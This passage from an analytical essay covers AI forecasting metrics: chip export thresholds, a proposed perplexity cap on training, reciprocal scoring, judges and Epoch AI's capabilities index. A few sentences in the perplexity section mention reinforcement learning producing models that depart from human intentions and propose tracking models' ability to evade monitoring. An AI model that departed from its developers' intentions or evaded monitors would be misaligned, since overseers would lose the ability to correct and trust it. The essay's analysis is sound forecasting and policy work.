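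Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, 32 below the limit of 2,400. It uses the same silicon die as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with much of the circuitry switched off. Its density is therefore 2.9, also just below the limit of 3.2. A chip with the same performance on a third of the area would have had a density of 8.7 and needed a licence, so the unused silicon helped the H20 avoid the licence requirement.

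The same rule covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia removed about a tenth of its cores and sold the card in China as the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Needed a licence from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Free until the 2023 rule |
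| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 | Needed a licence from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 | Free until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

A bet that the 2023 rule would worsen the best AI chip Nvidia could freely sell in China would have won if resolved on total processing performance (TPP), which fell 85% from the H800 to the H20. It would have lost if resolved on memory bandwidth, which rose 19%, or on link speed, which more than doubled.

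### The H20 in training and in use

The H20 has 15% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP) (2,368 versus 15,824) and 119% of its memory bandwidth (4.0 versus 3.35 TB/s). The measure that matters depends on the workload.

Pre-training needs mostly arithmetic. At 40% of their peak, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. The same number of H20s would need 196 days at the same utilisation, so a developer would have to buy nearly seven times as many to finish in 29 days. The 2023 limit was effective at making large pre-training runs slow and expensive.

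Writing answers for a single user depends more on memory, because the chip has to fetch all the weights for each token:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the weights.

For a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, or 70 gigabytes, the maximum speed is 57 tokens per second on the restricted chip, the H20, which is faster than the 48 on an H100.

That advantage disappears when one chip serves many users at once and shares each fetched weight among them. The H20's arithmetic speed limits it to about 2,100 tokens per second in total for this model, and the H100 overtakes it at around 44 simultaneous users. With several hundred users, the H100 could be almost seven times as fast. This calculation leaves out the data a chip has to reread for each user's conversation. Long conversations and long chains of reasoning increase that data, which raises the number of users at which the H100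 overtakes the H20.

Reinforcement learning falls between these cases, because the model has to generate huge numbers of practice answers before training can reward the good ones. If reinforcement learning and long reasoning drive most progress, as Ord thought possible, a limit on TPP restricts a shrinking part of what makes AI capable.

The US government responded in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that the H20, and any chip matching its memory bandwidth or link speed, would need an export licence. It allowed sales again in July, then agreed in August to take 15% of the revenue. A January 2026 rule loosened the restrictions much further by allowing case-by-case licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, which was already on sale, also qualifies with a TPP of about 20,900, so this time the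 government seems to have set the limits to fit existing chips. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, remained ineligible.

The new limit includes memory bandwidth, which closes the main gap in the 2023 rule, but the compute and bandwidth thresholds are so high that a licensed buyer can get a chip with 6.7 times the H20's TPP. The rule also only permits licence applications, so it doesn't guarantee that any chips will be delivered. A question on whether "China will get H200s in 2026" could be resolved by the rule, the first licence, the first shipment or Chinese regulators letting the chips in, and each has its own probability.

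### Earlier limits on computers

The United States had faced this before with export limits on whole computers. In the 1990s it measured their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and from 1996 selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in a country such as China or Russia required a licence. Desktop computers soon reached that level. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 surrounded by tanks, because the export rules classed it as a supercomputer.

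The government raised the limit to 6,500 MTOPS in 1999, to 12,500 and then 28,000 in 2000, to 85,000 in 2001 and to 190,000 in 2002. By then it was 95 times its 1996 level, having doubled about every 11 months. The limit mostly followed what ordinary buyers could already get, since a ban on machines that anyone can buy elsewhere achieves little. A forecaster using it as a proxy for militarily useful computing would have wrongly concluded that the threshold for dangerous computing was rising at the same rate. Buyers could also connect many small computers into a powerful cluster, which a limit on single machines didn't catch. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with another measure, and then had to keep raising the limit under that one too.

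AI chips are easier to control because only a few companies can make the best ones and a data centre needs thousands of them. But the limit for licensed sales to China has risen from 2,400 to 21,000 in just over two years, and consumer hardware such as the RTX 4090 can reach a limit meant for data centres.

### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit on what training achieves instead of on what goes into it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the pre-training loss:

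log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ, given the text before it),

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, 0.70 means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 50% (as a geometric mean). He wants developers to agree on "common limits" that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models better.

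Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". The proposal gives forecasters a metric, but it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

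A perplexity threshold accounts for better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. If an algorithm gets more out of the same training compute, the model's perplexity falls. For this reason, a commenter called Tenobrus, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity much better than compute alone.

But the measure depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two developers' models predict the same 1,000-word text equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If the first developer splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,600, their log-perplexities per token are 0.69 and 0.56, so a limit of 0.68 would stop only the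 second developer. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, as long as everyone used the same text.

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer responded with stronger objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He values loss as a research tool but notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

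Kaplan also objects that companies could, with almost no drawback, change their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Another objection is that a company that can't improve pre-training would put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

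In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue despite a cap. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, he fitted scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index to perplexity (adjusted for differences in tokens) and release date. At fixed perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

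A cap could have a smaller effect than that. Ivanov's models come from a period when companies were free to improve pre-training, and under a cap companies would move people and chips to whatever was still allowed. His sample also starts after developers had learned to train reasoning models. The 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 took about seven months. At 6.9 points a year, it would have taken more than two years, assuming that Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scales are comparable. The limit would not stop another invention from producing a gain that large.

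*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler choice of training data. The three also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so that progress would jump if the limit were lifted or broken.

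They still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary slowdown would provide more time and companies could amend a flawed standard later. Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the danger the limit is meant to prevent, but developers have no agreed unit for evading monitors or speeding up research.

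## Ways to settle questions that depend less on one metric

Kaplan's proposal to track several measures alongside loss uses an old forecasting method. When no single metric follows the target closely, a question writer can use several, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason.

### Clusters of questions

Tetlock proposed grouping short-term questions into clusters that bear on one large outcome. According to Karger and colleagues, the experts who nominated early indicators of an AI-driven industrial revolution had to balance high correlation with the long-run outcome against low correlation among the indicators. These requirements conflict because two indicators that each have a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome must have a correlation of at least 0.8² − (1 − 0.8²) = 0.28 with each other. Overlap that comes from the outcome does no harm, but indicators that share some other cause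 are partly redundant.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that AI will be able to do an accountant's whole job by 2032. Three questions resolve in 2029: whether AI has passed the professional exams, whether it has kept a real company's books for a year, and whether the largest accounting firms have halved their graduate hiring. Say each has a 60% chance of resolving yes if the 2032 target will be met and a 20% chance if it won't. One yes then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2 = 3. The combined effect of three yeses depends on how the indicators are related.

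| Relation between the indicators, given the target | Odds multiplied by | Chance of the target after three yeses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27 | 87% |
| 50% chance that all three move together, otherwise independent | 3.9 | 50% |
| Always move together | 3 | 43% |

If the indicators always move together, a forecaster who multiplies the odds by three for each one counts the same evidence three times and ends up at 87% instead of 43%. Even the looser link in the middle row removes most of the benefit of having three questions. Three coding benchmarks would make a poor cluster, because a developer can raise all three scores at once by training a model heavily on code.

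Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe a simplified version of Tetlock's method that they used at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They started with scenarios for 2025, such as rising tension between the US and China while the AI industry declines. They broke each scenario into predictors, chose metrics for each predictor, and asked a crowd consisting mainly of graduate students to forecast the metrics. For each metric they calculated

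trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection from past data) / size of the projection's 95% confidence interval.

The crowd expected US-China trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the projection's $156 billion interval gives a departure of 0.9 toward more tension. The departures for Chinese visas, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace were 1.1, 0.5 and 0. Weighting all four equally gives an index of 0.6. If trade gets half the weight and the flights a tenth, the same forecasts give an index of 0.8.

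Page and colleagues didn't combine the predictors into a score for each scenario, because a second round of weighting would magnify errors in the choice of metrics. This was a good decision, since their predictor for remote work rested on a single metric with a departure of 5.2, which would have dominated the combined scores. The forecasts also date from 2020, when the pandemic could have cut both trade and visas, so two of the four signs of "tension" may have shared a cause unrelated to tension.

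There is little evidence for the method. CSET looked at the first 16 of these questions to resolve and found early signs that the crowd could tell when a metric would depart from its trend. That supports the forecasts of the metrics, but it is little evidence on whether the metrics together capture the scenario. Sempere likes the approach but notes that clusters take more resources and that forecasters can find similar questions dull. He also notes that a concept like "disempowering humanity" stays ambiguous no matter how many questions a cluster includes.

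### Predicting the other team

A cluster still needs indicators that resolve soon. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to score forecasts without any outcome. Organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two teams, and each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. The scores are ready within days, even for a question about the year 2100.

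It isn't obvious why rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers should produce honest forecasts. Suppose three people must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all enter zero, or all enter 100 million after a quick search, or all enter 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, the other two can win only by doing it as well, assuming that people who do the modelling arrive at the same answer.

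Karger and colleagues also give a more general model, in which a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. With squared-error penalties for both, the best forecast is

f = (α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected forecast of the others) / (α + π).

If a prize rewards matching another team's forecast, a forecaster who thinks that team is unbiased expects its forecast to be near the truth, so the best entry is the forecaster's honest estimate. But suppose the forecaster believes the chance of some AI milestone is 40% and expects the other team to say 20%. If the forecaster cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, the best entry is (0.40 + 3 × 0.20)/4 = 25%.

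Private information causes the same problem, because a forecaster who has seen an unreleased model has no reason to use that knowledge if the other team lacks it. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each member has a 10% chance of finding the same information, a team of 50 misses it 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰) and a team of 12 misses it 28% of the time. For secrets inside an AI company, each member's chance may be much lower than 10%.

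The researchers tested the incentive on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities less than four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to groups that could win prizes for accuracy, for closeness to a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. On a standardised error score where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the group predicting the panel and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group predicting the panel did slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group. The experiment is good evidence that this incentive makes people try harder, but much weaker evidence about questions decades ahead, because the superforecasters earned their reputation on similarly short-term questions.

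A second study, in August 2020, shows how the method can fail. Two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated US COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies. The teams didn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast deaths without any new policy, which could be compared with actual deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the true figure was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, and actual deaths had exceeded that by more than 200,000 before the end of September. If the other team's median for 2020 was also 280,000, a forecaster who entered the correct 379,000 would have earned a smaller bonus than one who entered 280,000.

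This objection is serious for AI, where forecasters have often made the same error. Before the 2025 Olympiad, superforecasters gave an AI gold medal a 2.3% chance. Reciprocal scoring would have given a better score to a forecaster who entered 2% than to one who entered 30%. In their later report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They suggest "shadowing", or asking each long-term question twice, once for the outcome and once for the other team's forecast. Forecasters get quick feedback on the second version, and organisers can check how well the two scores agree once the outcome is known.

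### Human and automated judges

A judge can rule on the target itself instead of a proxy. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a companion project to the AI Forecasting Dictionary, recruited volunteer AI researchers to do this for any forecasting project that asked. One purpose was to settle questions about things nobody had tried. Suppose a question asks whether an AI that learns only by playing against itself will be superhuman at the board game Othello by 2020. It could resolve no just because nobody built one. The Council could instead rule on whether someone with 2020's technology and a fixed budget would almost certainly have succeeded.

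That wording would also remove the trivial pathway from the Angry Birds question, because the sceptic and the optimist would then base their forecasts on their real views of AI. It would also help with Metaculus' question on weakly general AI, where an Atari game may be delaying resolution.

Expert judgement costs money unless the experts volunteer. If five experts each spend two hours on a ruling at $150 an hour, it costs $1,500, which is cheap for one question about AGI but comes to $1.5 million for a tournament of 1,000 questions. The people best able to judge may also work for AI companies or have forecasts to defend. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question requires a majority of its panel to agree that AGI exists, and panellists who forecast AGI for 2050 might be slow to agree in 2030 that it had arrived.

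Forecasters also have to predict how the panel will rule. If each judge independently has an 80% chance of reading the question as its writer meant it, most judges on a panel of three will do so 90% of the time, and most on a panel of five 94% of the time. Extra judges don't help if they all misread the question in the same way. The Council kept a public database of its verdicts, which gives forecasters precedents to work from. It could also pick judges at random for each verdict, which makes lobbying harder but the ruling less predictable.

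A language model is a much cheaper judge than a person, and forecasters can test it beforehand by seeing how it rules on an invented news report. The test is useful only if the question's rules fix the model's version and instructions, because Costa cites evidence that the same answers can get different scores from different language models. But a model named in 2026 may no longer be available in 2030. The automated judges that Bosse and colleagues tested were wrong on about 5% of questions, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

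Organisers could use AI models from different developers to settle each question first, then send it to a human panel if the models' answers differ or a forecaster appeals. If 10% of questions reached the panel, settling a tournament of 1,000 questions would cost about $150,000 plus the cost of running the models. The panel should also check a random sample of the questions on which the models' answers matched, since the same misleading headline can still lead models from different developers to the same wrong answer.

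### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) is a composite measure that can outlast the tests it contains. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, using a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. For each model and benchmark,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI score), and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model scores 50% when C equals D, and with a steeper slope, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. Epoch AI estimates all three from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or training compute. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

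Models that took several tests link those tests, which makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an old and a new test both have a slope of 0.1. Model A takes only the old test and scores 50%. Model B scores 90% on the old test and 20% on the new one. Model C takes only the new test and scores 60%. The log odds put B 22 points above A and C 18 points above B, so C is 40 points above A.

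The best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have gained 14 points a year on the index since September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models have gained 6. Epoch AI still gave both figures in November 2026. They are good evidence of faster progress on the kinds of test in the index, but a 14-point gain has no fixed meaning outside it. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model's score rises from 19% to 81% when it goes from 7 points below the test's difficulty to 7 points above. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same gain raises the score from 36% to 64%.

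Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks, since a time horizon in hours is easier to interpret. According to Epoch AI, 5 points on the index corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's figure of 129 days. Both measures rely heavily on tasks that a program can mark, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

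Estimates of how much progress has accelerated depend on what the analyst compares. Epoch AI has also split the index by date instead of by type of model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, made a similar split on an earlier scale.

| Comparison | Slower rate per year | Faster rate per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6 | 14 | 2.3 |
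| Before and after April 2024 | About 8 | About 15 | 1.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, before and after April 2024 | 0.352 | 0.689 | 1.95 |

A bet that progress had "at least doubled in speed" would win on the first comparison and lose on the other two. The first doesn't compare two separate periods, since developers released some of the best non-reasoning models after the first reasoning models. Ho and colleagues also tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, and it reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

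The choice of tests also affects the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures. The index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks all sped up, but a second version of WeirdML did not. This may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for, or because it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The three measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easy to use because a program can check answers. The rise from 6 to 14 points is therefore weak evidence about AI's progress at tasks such as negotiating a contract.

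A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that uses images, while some Google models showed the reverse. Adding coding tests would therefore help Anthropic's ranking. In their method, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

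These choices matter little for long trends. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the index with one built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. That still leaves a typical disagreement of √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31 standard deviations. In that paper's data the frontier moves 1.16 standard deviations a year, so the disagreement equals about three months of progress.

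The leading company can easily change within three months. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 and Claude Opus 5 161.6, each with a 90% interval of about three points either way. Scores can also shift slightly when Epoch AI adds results for other models. The index is therefore a good metric for a question about several years of progress but a poor one for a monthly bet on the best model.

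### Rules for a question that runs for years

Whatever the metric, the rules have to cover what happens if it changes. For example, a question might read, "Will AI be able to do freelance work by 2028? Resolves yes if an AI scores 80% on the Remote Labor Index." This wording leaves the deadline ambiguous and doesn't specify which version of the index counts, who has to run the test, how many attempts the system gets or what happens if the index disappears.

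A version clause has to explain how to convert the threshold if a new test replaces the old one. Costa recommends running the same set of systems on both tests. The estimate that it takes 23 to 31 systems to detect a 10% change in slope assumes their scores are as spread out as those in the existing comparisons. For the same noise, the number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the spread, so doubling the spread would cut 31 systems to about eight. Costa therefore advises choosing systems from across the old score range and from different model families.

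*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks AI prices adjusted for quality, links generations of tests through benchmarks instead. It fits ten anchor benchmarks first, so that sparse results from new tests can't distort the scale, and repeats the fit with other anchors in case models had seen some of the answers.

The question could be rewritten like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Title | Will an AI system match professionals on at least 80% of ordinary freelance projects before 1 January 2029? |
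| Target | A customer can give an AI system an ordinary freelance project that needs only a computer, and get work at least as good as a professional's without human help. If the rules leave a case open, the judges follow this sentence. |
| Metric | One system attempts every project in the Remote Labor Index once, at no more than the professional's fee. The version is the one in use on 5 December 2026. Human graders compare the results. |
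| Sources | The makers of the index come first. If they publish no result for the second half of 2028, an independent group's run on the same projects counts. A developer's own figure counts only if an independent group has reproduced it. |
| New version | If nobody can run the old version, the judges convert the threshold using at least eight systems that took both versions, with old scores from below 20% to above 70%. |
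| Last resort | If the sources and the conversion give no clear answer, the judges give the best available system 50 new freelance projects. It needs 40 successes. |
| Judges | The organisers name three people at the start. None may work for an AI developer, own shares in one or forecast on the question. They publish their reasons. |
| Annulment | The judges annul the question only if they can't run the 50-project test. |

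The question's title states the target because many people read nothing else, as seems to have happened with the traders who bet on an Olympiad gold at 82 cents in 2026. The second source helps only if it can keep publishing when the first stops. If each has an 80% chance of still publishing in 2028 and the two are independent, the chance that at least one is still publishing is 96%. If both depend on the same funder, that chance may be hardly better than 80%.

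The 50-project test is rough but usable. A system with a true success rate of 70% would have an 8% chance of passing it by luck, and a system with a true rate of 90% would have a 1% chance of failing. When the question opens, the organisers would have to set money aside to pay professionals to do the same 50 projects. At $500 a project, that is $25,000, not including pay for the graders.

Suppose the changes raise s, the chance that the question resolves yes if the target is met, from 0.6 to 0.85, and lower f, the chance that it resolves yes if the target isn't met, from 0.2 to 0.08. These figures are guesses. If the target starts with a 50% chance of being met, a yes would raise that chance to 75% on the old question and 91% on the new one. A no would lower it to 33% on the old question and 14% on the new one. Even with the changes, f stays above zero because developers can still train for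 the kinds of project in the index, and those projects may be tidier than customers' usual ones.

Because the rewritten question states its target, organisers can ask forecasters for both the probability that the question resolves yes and the probability that the target is met. They can score the first against the outcome and the second by reciprocal scoring. In the example near the start, a forecaster would enter 44% for the question and 60% for expert-level AI, and the reader would no longer have to guess s and f to work out one from the other.
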